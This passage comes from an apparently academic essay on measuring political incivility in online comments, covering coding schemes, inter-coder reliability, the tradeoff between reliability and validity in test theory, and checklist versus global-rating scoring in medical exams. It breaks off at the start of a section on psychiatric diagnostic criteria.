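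Comments on the website were significantly more likely to be uncivil than those on Facebook. Rowe wrote in a summary of the study that, among the forms of impoliteness, only aspersions and sarcasm differed significantly between the two platforms. These were among the less reliable codes, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.71. Coders agreed perfectly on vulgarity and on disparaging remarks about how someone talks, but neither differed significantly between the platforms. If Rowe had kept only the codes with the best agreement, the study would have found no significant difference in any form of impoliteness.

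In *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, Muddiman (2017) divided the concept in a third way. Personal-level incivility is impoliteness, such as insults, obscenity or yelling. Public-level incivility is a violation of the norms of the political process, such as refusing to compromise, spreading misinformation or taking secret foreign donations. Two coders applied these categories to news coverage of four US political events and agreed about equally well on both, with alphas of 0.77 and 0.78.

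Public-level incivility sounds like Papacharissi's civility, but the two overlap less than one would expect. Muddiman's list has no code for threats to rights, and it includes refusals to cooperate, which Papacharissi coded as impolite. Accusations of lying are impolite for Papacharissi, a matter of tone for Coe and colleagues, and a public-level violation for Muddiman. Two percentages for "incivility" from this literature may therefore measure different behavior. Even for one set of messages, the total can vary widely with the definition. Papacharissi's sample was 14% uncivil, 22% impolite, and 30% one or the other.

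More recently, Patricia Rossini has proposed keeping "incivility" for tone and using "intolerance" for expressions that threaten democratic values. Her proposal keeps Papacharissi's distinction but changes the terms, so that what Papacharissi called merely impolite is now uncivil. In comments on news websites and Facebook, incivility and intolerance, in Rossini's sense, occurred in different kinds of discussion.

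### Do coders agree more on surface features?

If agreement depended mainly on how visible a feature is, coders should agree most on vulgarity and capital letters and least on sarcasm, stereotypes and threats to rights. The table gives figures for four studies, taken from Papacharissi's article, Esau's database entry and its companion, *Incivility (Hate Speech/Incivility)* (Esau, 2021). The fourth study, Seely's *Virtual Vitriol* (2017), compared political news forums and treated impoliteness as part of incivility. A dash means there is no separate figure.

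| Form | Papacharissi (reliability index) | Coe and colleagues (alpha) | Rowe (kappa) | Seely (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Name-calling or insults | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Aspersions | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 | – |
| Accusations of lying | – | 0.73 | – | 0.80 |
| Shouting (capitals, exclamation marks) | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Sarcasm | – | – | 0.71 | 0.79 |
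| Stereotypes | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Threats to individual rights | 0.91 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Threats to democracy | 0.89 | – | 0.66 | – |

Vulgarity had the highest agreement, or tied for it, in three of the four studies, and sarcasm was near the bottom wherever it was measured. But the other results in the table don't fit very well with the idea that coders agree more on features that are easier to spot. Rowe's coders agreed more on threats to rights than on name-calling. Seely's coders agreed perfectly on discriminatory language, one of three codes for stereotypes, but less well on shouting, even though capital letters are easy to see.

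A better explanation is probably how much judgment each rule requires. Seely's coders had to decide whether capitals were "excessive", and Coe's whether a word was "mean-spirited". It can be easier to tell whether somebody advocates restricting a group's rights, at least when they do it outright. That may partly explain Rowe's 0.86, since coders also agree when they all pass over veiled proposals.

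Some of the high figures may also rest on very few cases. Incivility was rare on both of Rowe's platforms, so a handful of comments could have greatly changed the kappa for threats to rights.

Papacharissi's column needs a correction before anyone compares it with the others. The index in that study, by Perreault and Leigh, assumes that two coders choosing between "yes" and "no" would agree half the time by chance, however rare the category is. For a yes-or-no code it works out as

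I = √(2 × Aₒ − 1)

where Aₒ is observed agreement, so a score of 0.91 means that the coders agreed on about 91% of the messages. If each coder called about 14% of messages uncivil, as the final results suggest, chance agreement was 0.14² + 0.86², or about 0.76, and kappa would have been roughly 0.65. The same calculation for impoliteness gives about 0.70. Both figures are respectable, but they are a long way from 0.9, and the order of the two has reversed.

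There is a more serious gap in that study. Two-thirds of the impolite messages contained sarcasm, capitals or other covert rudeness, all of which went into the "other" category, and Papacharissi gives no separate agreement figure for it. The most common kind of impoliteness in the sample was therefore also the one whose reliability is unknown. Leaving it out would have made the list tidier and lost much of what the coders found. (The only items with complete agreement were the type of message and its length, and a word processor had counted the words.)

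### Scoring respect directly

A comment without insults isn't necessarily respectful, since its writer may just have ignored everyone else. *Explicit civility* (Heinbach, 2022) describes codebooks that look for positive signs of civility instead. In a study by Heinbach and Lena Wilms, three coders rated comments from a German consultation on the future of public broadcasting for two such signs. One was a polite greeting or farewell, such as "Have a good weekend", and the other was an expression of respect, such as thanks, praise or "I respect your opinion". The coders rated each sign on a four-point scale from "clearly not present" to "clearly present". Alpha was 0.80 for greetings and farewells and 0.71 for expressions of respect.

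With this approach, silence no longer counts as respect. But polite phrases still do, so the comment about immigrants would get a high score.

The Discourse Quality Index has a similar problem. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) designed it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* to measure how closely a political debate follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principles for fair argument. One of its codes is respect for the groups that a policy is meant to help. A speech scores 0 if it makes only negative statements about the group, 1 if it makes neither positive nor negative ones, and 2 if it makes at least one explicitly positive statement, even if it also makes negative ones. Other codes cover respect toward other people's demands and toward counterarguments.

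Suppose a commenter opposes giving immigrant parents a vote on a school council but adds, "I wish them well." Because that is an explicitly positive statement about immigrants, the wording of the scale would give the comment the top mark for respect toward the group the commenter wants to exclude. Yet Steenbergen and colleagues describe this kind of respect as acknowledging the needs and rights of different social groups, which the comment fails to do. The indicator doesn't match the definition, and more careful coders wouldn't fix that.

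The index also omits sincerity, a part of the construct that the researchers couldn't measure well. Habermas's theory requires speakers to be sincere, and Steenbergen and colleagues accept that this matters. But coders would have to guess at speakers' true preferences, which would introduce a lot of error. Steenbergen and colleagues state the omission openly, so readers of the scores know that strategic courtesy and real respect can look the same. In *Conclusion and research outlook*, part of a later book on the index, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) reported successful reliability tests but added that these don't automatically make the measure valid.

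Tobias Zimmermann's 2017 adaptation, which Heinbach also describes, fixes some of this. Zimmermann coded 1,176 online comments and 381 letters to the editor about the renaming of streets and squares in German towns. He counted a comment as explicitly respectful only if its positive statements about others clearly outweighed the negative ones. He also added a bottom category, borrowed from Papacharissi, for comments that mainly threatened democracy, used negative stereotypes or questioned people's liberties. Alpha was 0.89 for a separate yes-or-no code for such anti-democratic comments, and only a little above 0.73 for the full respect scale. This looks like another case of a latent judgment being coded more reliably than a judgment about tone. However, Heinbach reports these as intracoder figures, which show whether one coder stayed consistent over time, not whether two coders agreed.

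### Four comments under three codebooks

The table shows the effect of these choices by applying three of the codebooks to the comment about immigrants and three other invented comments from the same newspaper. The last column uses Heinbach and Wilms's scale for expressions of respect.

| Comment | Papacharissi | Coe and colleagues | Heinbach and Wilms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a damn stupid way to read the budget. But you're right that the bus money is gone, so how would you get the kids home?" | Impolite but civil | Uncivil (vulgarity, aspersion) | Rather present |
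| The comment about immigrants | Polite but uncivil (threat to rights) | Civil | Clearly present |
| "Brilliant plan. Close the library and watch the reading scores soar." | Impolite ("other") but civil | Civil, or uncivil if the coder counts the sarcasm as an aspersion | Clearly not present, unless the coder takes "brilliant" at face value |
| "Welcome to the district! I was nervous at my first meeting too. Come and sit with us on Tuesday." | Polite and civil | Civil | Rather not present |

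A moderator who removed uncivil comments under Coe and colleagues' codebook would delete the budget comment, whose writer concedes a point and asks a real question, and leave the comment about immigrants. Under Papacharissi's codebook, the moderator would do the opposite. A newspaper that promoted the comments with the most explicit respect would put the comment about immigrants at the top of the page.

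The welcome is arguably the most respectful of the four, but it contains no thanks, praise or approval, so it scores low in the last column. It would score higher on Heinbach and Wilms's other item, because "Welcome" is a greeting.

Coders would probably disagree most about the library comment, because it uses words of praise to express scorn. If they judged only the words, they would agree with each other but label it wrongly. Rowe and Seely instead gave sarcasm its own code, and their coders agreed on it less than on swearing but well enough to use it.

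### Training coders and adding raters

Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021), in *Better Crowdcoding*, tested whether better instructions help untrained people to code civility. They chose 30 online posts, half civil and half uncivil. Four trained students had already coded the posts with an alpha of 0.77 and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then recruited 217 other students and 677 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Before coding all 30 posts, each person received a 572-word codebook, a practice round of seven posts with feedback, both, or neither. Everyone saw a short description of the two labels. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the trained team's answer.

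Among the paid workers, average accuracy rose from 67% with neither form of help to 73% with both. Alpha hardly moved, from 0.36 to 0.38. Among the students, the four groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, and alpha stayed between 0.21 and 0.25. So coders can get closer to the intended answer without agreeing noticeably more with each other. (All the alphas were low partly because the researchers had deliberately included difficult posts.)

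The codebook and the practice round also each made people more likely to call any post uncivil, so they caught more of the uncivil posts but wrongly flagged more of the civil ones. A single agreement figure would not show this shift.

Budak and colleagues then used the answers to simulate majority votes by groups of different sizes. Three paid workers who had done the practice round reached 77% accuracy. Workers with neither form of help never reached 75%, however many voted. Their accuracy peaked at five voters, then fell until the largest groups did about as well as one person. Majority voting can correct individual mistakes but not a misreading that most of the voters share.

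In the simulations, giving workers a codebook was never the best use of money. Budak and colleagues still consider codebooks important because researchers need them to define and document the concept. The accuracy figures also depend on the codebook, because they measure how closely workers agreed with a trained team that had used the same one. That codebook followed Coe and colleagues in treating incivility mainly as needless disrespect. A worker who shared Papacharissi's view and labeled a courteous post uncivil because it excluded people might therefore have been marked wrong.

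### Does incivility depend on who is reading?

All these codebooks treat incivility as a property of a message. Other researchers have asked ordinary readers what they find uncivil, and the readers' judgments don't always match the coders'.

Muddiman turned examples from the coded news coverage into 24 one-sentence descriptions of politicians and political broadcasters, and 258 Americans rated each from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil). The average was 3.88 for personal-level violations, 3.42 for public-level ones and 1.68 for civil behavior. A second experiment with 1,024 people produced the same order. Participants saw both kinds of violation as uncivil, but rated bad manners as worse. This is almost the reverse of Papacharissi's ranking, in which well-mannered attacks on people's rights are more alarming than rudeness.

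Muddiman also checked which statements readers rated in similar ways. Of the 16 statements that the coders had assigned to one level or the other, four were grouped with the opposite level. Readers rated misleading advertisements, phony advertisements and a "shadowy" campaign by interest groups more like yelling and insults than like refusals to compromise. This directly tests what Krippendorff called semantical validity, and readers' ratings only partly supported the coders' categories, even though agreement among the coders had been acceptable.

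Party loyalty also affected the ratings. In the first experiment, people rated the same behavior 2.90 on average when the politician was from their own party and 3.35 when the politician was from the other party.

Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2026), in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, go further and argue that incivility is only a perception that varies with the situation and the observer. They showed 1,884 Americans pairs of invented candidates. Each candidate had a few tweets, the last of which insulted or ridiculed the other party. The researchers randomly varied who the candidate was, what provoked the attack and how nasty the campaign had been. Participants rated the final tweet from 0 to 100 on how impolite and inappropriate it was.

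The researchers had predicted that people would mind an attack less when they had reason to expect it, but the opposite happened. Ratings were about 4 points higher when the candidate had stressed strength over empathy, and nearly 4 points higher when the campaign was already uncivil. The candidate's gender and political outsider status, retaliation, and the moral nature of the issue made no significant difference. Vargiu and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the whole situation and not just the tweet, or that the descriptions of aggression primed them to notice it.

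Differences between observers were somewhat larger. Participants rated the same kinds of attack 6 to 7 points higher when the attacker belonged to the other party rather than their own. Participants who scored higher on authoritarian aggression (a readiness to approve of harming others on behalf of an authority) gave lower ratings, though this is only a correlation. Each additional point on the seven-point scale went with a rating 1.9 points lower, so people at opposite ends would differ by about 11 points.

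These findings don't justify the title. A shift of 4 points is small on a scale where the ratings had a standard deviation of 23, and most of the situations tested made no detectable difference. The claim also follows partly from the definition, because Vargiu and colleagues define incivility as impoliteness that people judge to be inappropriate. They also tested only insults and ridicule, and the reader's personality matters much less to whether a proposal would take away somebody's vote.

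Still, the experiments are a problem for anyone who wants one correct label for each comment. The usual reply is that researchers can't compare anything without a fixed standard. Steenbergen and colleagues similarly say that a measure should be general enough to use in different areas of research. A fixed standard is even more necessary for comparisons over time. Suppose readers called 30% of a newspaper's comments uncivil in 2006 and 15% in 2026. The discussion might have improved, or the readers might have grown used to insults. If coders with an unchanged codebook found insults in 20% of the comments in both years, the second explanation would be much more likely.

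This is a good argument for having a shared codebook, but it doesn't settle what the codebook should contain. Papacharissi pointed out that words which once counted as name-calling have since become acceptable, so a list of insults from 2006 would gradually stop measuring what it was meant to, even if coders agreed perfectly on how to apply it. A rule about what a comment proposes to do to other people, such as Rowe's rule on restricting their rights, should last longer. Researchers using either would still need to ask readers from time to time whether the labels match what they see.

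## Must validity fall when reliability rises?

In the earlier example of 100 comments, replacing the definition of incivility with a list of insults raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.90 but lowered the correlation between Coder A's labels and the panel's verdicts from 0.80 to 0.35. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of measurement error in psychology, doesn't imply that validity always falls when reliability rises, but it does show when a tighter codebook helps and when it hurts.

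### How error weakens a correlation

Suppose a researcher compares a set of codes, x, with a criterion, y, such as the verdicts of a panel of readers. The two will correlate less than they should if either contains random error:

r_xy = ρ × √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the correlation the researcher observes. Each reliability, r_xx or r_yy, is the correlation that measure would have with an independent repetition of itself. The error-free correlation, ρ, is the one the researcher would observe if neither measure contained random error.

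Schmidt and Hunter call this the attenuation formula in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*. They imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people to measure the correlation between perceptual speed and general mental ability. One reports 0.45 and the other 0.30. The first used scales with a reliability of 0.90, and the second used shorter scales with a reliability of 0.60. Dividing 0.45 by 0.90 and 0.30 by 0.60 gives 0.50 in both cases, so the reported correlations differ only because the second researcher's scales contained more measurement error.

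If the criterion contains no error, r_yy is 1 and the formula becomes

validity = ρ × √r_xx

For a code, r_xx is the correlation between the labels that two coders assign independently. When both coders use a yes-or-no label equally often, as they did in the 100 comments, kappa equals this correlation and can be used as r_xx in the formula.

Reliability therefore limits validity. Since ρ can't be higher than 1, a code with a reliability of 0.50 can't correlate with its construct above 0.71. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because ρ can be close to zero even when the coders agree perfectly.

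The usual cutoffs also have no special role in the formula. Schmidt and Hunter point out that at a reliability of 0.70 the observed correlation is still 16% too low on average, even if the other measure is perfect. The loss shrinks gradually as reliability rises and disappears only at 1.00.

### A broad code against a narrow one

Now compare two ways to code the newspaper's comments. With the broad code, coders judge whether a comment is uncivil under the researcher's full definition. They often disagree, so its reliability is only 0.50, but it covers most of the construct and has an error-free correlation of 0.9 with it. With the narrow code, coders look only for insults. Its reliability is 0.90 and its error-free correlation is 0.6. (All four numbers are invented.)

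Broad code: 0.9 × √0.50 = 0.64

Narrow code: 0.6 × √0.90 = 0.57

The broad code is the better measure of civility, although its reliability would fail every usual standard in content analysis. The narrow code overtakes it only if the broad code's reliability is below

0.90 × (0.6 / 0.9)² = 0.40.

Better coders could raise the narrow code's validity only slightly. Even if they agreed perfectly on every insult, the code's validity would be 0.60, and the break-even point would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44.

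The result depends heavily on how much of the construct the narrow code loses. If its error-free correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.6, its validity would be 0.76, well above the broad code's 0.64. With these reliabilities, the narrow code is more valid whenever its error-free correlation is above 0.67. A revision that only clears up bad wording need not lose any of the construct. If it raises the broad code's reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 and leaves the error-free correlation at 0.9, validity rises from 0.64 to 0.80.

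An agreement test gives no information about the error-free correlation. To estimate it, the researcher correlates the codes with a criterion and divides the result by the square root of the reliability. For the list of insults in the 100 comments, that gives 0.35 / √0.90, or about 0.37. For the original codebook, it gives 0.80 / √0.60, or about 1.03, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

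Schmidt and Hunter explain that such values come from sampling error or from using the wrong reliability coefficient. Either could be the cause here. There were only 100 comments, and corrected correlations from small samples can be far off. The kappa of 0.60 may also be the wrong coefficient, because it describes both coders together, while the 0.80 belongs to Coder A, who may have been better than Coder B.

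### Averaging several coders

A researcher who wants higher reliability can also keep the broad code and average the labels of several coders. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where k is the number of coders and r₁ is the reliability of one coder. For four coders and the broad code, this is 4 × 0.50 / (1 + 3 × 0.50), or 0.80. The table shows what averaging does to both codes.

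| Coders | Broad code: reliability | Broad code: validity | Narrow code: reliability | Narrow code: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Averaging improves the broad code a lot because most of that code's weakness is random error, which averaging reduces. But it hardly improves the narrow code, because it can't restore the part of the construct that the code leaves out.

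For a yes-or-no code, the average is the share of coders who said "uncivil". A comment that divides readers evenly gets a score near 0.5, so the average, unlike a majority vote, also preserves valid disagreement. Under the theory, that disagreement counts as error in any single coder's label.

Four coders cost about four times as much as one. Content analysts often test agreement on a sample and then have one person label each remaining comment. Most of their data then have the reliability in the first row of the table, however many people took part in the test.

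The formula also holds only if the coders' errors are independent. Suppose that half the variation in each coder's labels is still error unique to that coder, but only a quarter comes from civility and the other quarter from a bias all the coders share, perhaps because they all learned to flag exclamation marks. Two coders' labels would still correlate at 0.50, so the agreement test would give the same result. But one coder's validity would be 0.50, four coders would reach only 0.63, and adding more could never raise it above 0.71. The narrow code would then be more valid than a single coder using the broad code, and nearly as valid as a team of four.

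Something like this may explain why majority votes in Budak and colleagues' simulations became less accurate with more than five untrained workers. It also means high agreement can be a bad sign when coders are no more accurate individually. If two teams have equally accurate members, the team whose members agree less will produce the better average, because its members make different mistakes.

### Loevinger's attenuation paradox

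People who believe reliability and validity trade off against each other often cite the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who named the attenuation paradox in 1954. Her argument concerned tests with many items. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to earlier work by Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker.

If a test has 100 equally difficult questions, each perfectly reliable, anyone who can answer one can answer all of them, so the only possible scores are 0 and 100. The test can't distinguish a good student from an excellent one. If ability follows a normal distribution and half the students score 100, the score correlates only about 0.80 with ability. Less reliable questions would spread out the scores and could measure ability better. In a numerical example in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items* (Tucker, 1946), a 100-item test was most valid when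 the correlation between items was below 0.3.

This is consistent with the attenuation formula. In the example, reliability rises to 1, but the error-free correlation drops to 0.80 because the score has lost its intermediate values.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is the wrong tool for discussing the paradox because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a suitable coefficient, the paradox still occurs, but under fewer conditions. Lord also thought people greatly exaggerated how often it arises in real aptitude and achievement tests.

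The numbers support Lord on that. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which applies to items as well as coders, 100 items that correlate 0.3 with one another have a combined reliability of 0.98. Few tests are that reliable. Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* reports average correlations between items of 0.11 on an impulsivity scale and 0.15 on a neuroticism scale. Tucker also thought it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low, according to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*.

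More recently, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, apply the same name to a different problem, in which test developers select the items that correlate most strongly with one another and end up covering a narrower part of the construct. The test with only two possible scores, by contrast, could cover the right content and still lose the differences between people. Loss of content is the more serious worry for codebooks, and it can happen without extremely high reliability.

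Revelle gives the formula for it. If a researcher adds up k codes, the validity of the total is

r_yk = k × r̄_y / √(k + k × (k − 1) × r̄)

where r̄_y is the average correlation of a single code with the criterion and r̄ is the average correlation between the codes. Since r̄ appears only in the denominator, codes that resemble one another make a less valid total, other things being equal.

If three narrow codes, each with a validity of 0.57, cover different kinds of incivility and correlate at 0.3 with each other, their total has a validity of 0.78. If they are three versions of the same code and correlate at 0.8, the total has a validity of only 0.61. The total's internal consistency, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, is 0.56 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, so a researcher who selected codes by internal consistency would choose the less valid measure.

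Revelle found the same pattern in data on household tasks, in which the criterion was a person's gender. Four tasks of one kind, such as ironing and dusting or repairs and changing fuses, made a consistent scale, and two from each kind made a much less consistent one:

| Four-item scale | Internal consistency | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task, typically done by women | 0.82 | 0.58 |
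| One kind of task, typically done by men | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Two tasks of each kind | 0.59 | 0.71 |

This is evidence about prediction, and Revelle openly prefers prediction to theories about constructs. A mixed scale may predict gender well without measuring any single thing. When the researcher already believes a construct has several parts, as with civility, low consistency is a weaker objection to a mixed scale.

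Loevinger's original paradox hardly affects a single yes-or-no code, which already has only two values. The problem of similar items matters when researchers combine several codes into an incivility score and drop those that don't correlate with the rest.

### Breadth against precision

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser borrowed the terms "bandwidth" and "fidelity" from communication engineering to make a different argument in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). An employer with an hour to spend on each applicant can use it to answer one question precisely or many questions roughly. Rough answers are often good enough early on, when the employer can still correct a mistake, but a final decision may need a precise answer.

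The newspaper faces the same choice. A broad but unreliable code might be useful for picking out comments that a moderator should read. If a program deletes comments automatically, the editor might prefer a narrow code that produces few errors within its scope.

Unlike Loevinger's paradox, this argument is about how to spend limited time. It does not imply that reliability itself damages validity, and with more time the employer or the newspaper could have both breadth and precision.

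Psychologists later disagreed about when to use broad measures. Ones and Viswesvaran's 1996 article, *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, favored broad personality measures for predicting an outcome as broad as overall job performance. A reply, *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argued that several narrow measures used together predict performance more accurately and explain it better.

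The calculation gives some support to the reply, since three different narrow codes reached a validity of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for one coder using the broad code. A researcher can therefore divide civility into narrow codes without losing validity, as long as the codes together cover the concept and the researcher doesn't drop the difficult ones. Like any split, this one may still miss whatever depends on how the parts combine.

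### Standardizing the conditions

Michael Kane's argument in *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982) bears most directly on codebooks. Kane defined an attribute by a range of possible observations, and a person's true value as the average over the whole range. A measurement is valid to the extent that it estimates this average accurately. Standardizing the conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same task, makes the results more consistent. But they may then be a poorer guide to results under other conditions, so validity can fall as reliability rises.

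A rule that tells coders to read every comment "as a newcomer to the discussion" standardizes the conditions in this sense. Suppose a researcher wants to know how civil a comment seems to readers in general, and that when coders read from their own perspectives, 50% of the variation in their labels reflects this general civility, 20% comes from their perspectives and 30% from random slips. Two coders' labels then correlate at 0.50. If the codebook fixes one perspective, its effect is the same for every coder, and the correlation rises to 0.70.

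If the codebook fixes a typical perspective, the validity of one coder's labels stays at 0.71, because each label still contains the same mixture. When four coders' labels are averaged, validity is 0.89 if their perspectives vary but 0.80 if the codebook fixes one, because averaging can't cancel the effect of a perspective they all share.

If the fixed perspective also makes the task easier and cuts random slips to a third, one coder's validity rises from 0.71 to 0.79, so the rule is worth having when only one person will label each comment. With four coders, validity is 0.83, still below the 0.89 they would reach with varied perspectives. If the researcher wants to know only how newcomers read the comments, the objection no longer applies, because the fixed perspective is part of the construct.

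For the same reason, agreement between coders can overstate reliability. Schmidt and Hunter discuss the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures and scorers look for signs of a motive such as the need for achievement. Two scorers' ratings of the same stories might correlate 0.70. If different scorers rated stories that the same people told about other pictures on another day, the correlation might be 0.30 or less. Similarly, if a researcher wants to measure how civil a commenter generally is, agreement about one comment doesn't account for how much that person's comments vary.

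Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, asks whether reliability should mean only that a result is repeatable or should also include how far it generalizes beyond the test. Under the broader definition, fixing the perspective might not raise reliability, and part of Kane's paradox would disappear. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, likewise traces some of these controversies to inconsistent definitions of reliability. But a different definition wouldn't recover the perspectives that the codebook excludes, so a researcher would still have to decide whether those perspectives belong to the construct.

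### When narrowing lowers validity

Whether validity falls therefore depends first on what kind of disagreement the new rule removes. If coders disagreed because the old rule was vague or they were careless, a better rule raises both reliability and validity. If they disagreed about comments that belong to the construct, and the new rule excludes those comments, the error-free correlation falls. Validity also falls if that correlation shrinks by a larger factor than the square root of reliability grows. In the main example, narrowing the concept multiplied the square root of reliability by 1.34 but cut the error-free correlation by a third, so validity dropped by about 11%.

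A single coder's random errors can be large enough to justify a narrower code, but averaging several coders' labels can reduce them. The case for a broad code is therefore strongest when several people label each comment and don't share a bias.

How much error is acceptable also depends on how the researcher will use the labels. A researcher comparing the total incivility of two newspapers over thousands of comments can tolerate many random errors, provided that coders wrongly flag about as many comments as they miss, but one deciding whether to ban a particular commenter can't. Correlations can hide a serious problem when comparing newspapers, because a code that finds half of the uncivil comments in every newspaper might rank the newspapers correctly but give half the true rate for each.

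*Managing validity versus reliability trade-offs in scale-building decisions* (2020) concludes that people who build psychological scales give validity priority in principle but mostly favor reliability when the two conflict. Content analysts face a similar temptation, because agreement between coders is much easier to calculate than the validity lost by narrowing a code.

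## What did medicine, psychiatry and hiring gain or lose by fixing their criteria?

Medical schools, psychiatrists and employers have replaced some expert judgment with fixed criteria, partly to make their decisions more consistent. Researchers later compared the results with outside evidence, such as doctors' level of training, released prisoners' new offences or employees' job performance. These comparisons give some idea of how much of a concept fixed criteria leave out in practice, which can't be worked out from the formulas alone.

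### Checklists in medical examinations

In the traditional clinical examination, a student examined one or two real patients, and the examiners asked whatever questions they thought best. Some students could get easier patients and more lenient examiners than others. *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (Newble, 2004) describes this examination as seriously limited in both validity and reliability. Many schools turned instead to the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which all students complete the same series of short stations. A student might ask an actor about chest pain at one station and examine a knee at the next.

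Examiners often score each station with a checklist, which *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* describes as a task-specific list of directly observable actions that the examiner marks as done or not done. A checklist for chest pain might include "asks whether the pain spreads to the arm" and "asks about smoking". The alternative is a global rating, the medical name for a holistic rating, in which an expert makes one overall judgment of a quality without adding up separate criteria. Examiners might rate how well organized the interview was, from poor to excellent.

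Cees van der Vleuten, Geoffrey Norman and Erik de Graaff questioned the move to checklists in *Pitfalls in the Pursuit of Objectivity* (1991). They distinguished objectivity, the goal of keeping an examiner's personal leanings out of the score, from "objectification", the use of devices such as detailed checklists for that purpose. They concluded that these devices don't automatically make scores more reliable and can lead examiners to measure trivial things.

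One reason is that much of the inconsistency in clinical examinations comes from the cases, not the examiners. A student who does well with chest pain may do badly with a headache. Suppose scores at any two stations correlate at only 0.20, even though examiners agree perfectly about what each student did. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.71 for an examination with ten stations and 0.83 for one with twenty. Better agreement can't raise either figure, because the examiners already agree. Newble likewise stresses that an OSCE must be long to be highly reliable.

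Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklist scores with experts' global ratings in an OSCE-style test of surgical skill. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station and corresponded better to the surgeons' level of training and to independent evaluations of the operative results. Some of the experts also filled in a checklist, but this did not make their global ratings more reliable or more valid.

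In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians each interview two actors playing patients, for 15 minutes at a time. The experienced physicians got the best global ratings but scored worse on the checklists than both the residents and the students, which is a reason to doubt that the checklists measured competence.

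The likely explanation is that experienced doctors can skip questions. A student who works through every standard question earns a point for each, while a doctor who hears one telling detail may follow it up and skip the rest. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues later studied recordings of interviews by students, residents and physicians to see how the experts' style differed (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002). In the 1999 study, however, the physicians were not significantly better at diagnosis, so their higher global ratings may partly reflect a confident manner that examiners associate with experience.

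In 2015 Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues published a systematic review of 45 studies that had used both kinds of scale to assess doctors or trainees in simulations. They pooled these reliability figures:

| | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed about equally well with checklists and global ratings, so van der Vleuten and colleagues were right that a checklist isn't inherently more reliable. Global ratings were more consistent between stations, as Regehr and colleagues had found. The global ratings' very high consistency between items is less impressive than it looks, because an examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks on everything.

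But checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76 in the review, and the two usually had similar relations to other variables, so the review doesn't support the worry that checklists generally fail to measure skill. Correcting the pooled figures for rater error with the attenuation formula gives 0.76 / √(0.81 × 0.78), or about 0.96, which would make the two almost the same measure. That figure is probably too high, since an examiner who fills in both scales can make the same mistake on each.

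The review also provides little evidence about the kind of task that Hodges and colleagues tested. Of its 45 studies, 22 concerned surgery, and most of the others concerned endoscopy, resuscitation or anesthesia. Skipping a step in surgery is often a mistake, but a doctor may skip a question because they already know enough.

Results from internal medicine are more reassuring about checklists. Residents in their first to fourth years of training completed 27 stations across three examinations. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, while ratings rose and checklist scores stayed flat at only one. But these doctors were all still in training, and the 1999 reversal appeared among doctors who had finished it.

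The wording of the items also matters. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, a study of 144 residents, raters recorded whether each action was "correct" and "timely". Their agreement on a videotaped subgroup was only 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness, although checklists are supposed to be the objective method. Checklist scores also did not correlate significantly with a knowledge test, while global ratings correlated weakly with it (0.27).

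A checklist worked much better in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians doing heart ultrasounds. The checklist distinguished levels of expertise and was more reliable than the global rating. Examiners scored its items on five-point scales, so they could record how well a physician did something instead of only whether the physician did it.

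The early alarm about checklists was therefore justified for yes-or-no lists on tasks where experts take shortcuts, but not for checklists in general. It was also not a good argument against the OSCE, because a school can give every student the same stations and still ask an expert for a global rating.

### Antisocial personality disorder

Psychiatrists changed the definition of psychopathy much more drastically. The American Psychiatric Association publishes its diagnoses and their criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The 1968 second edition followed an older clinical picture associated with the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. Clinicians looked for guiltlessness, disloyalty, irresponsibility, impulsiveness and a failure to learn from punishment. Many psychiatrists considered such descriptions subjective and unreliable.

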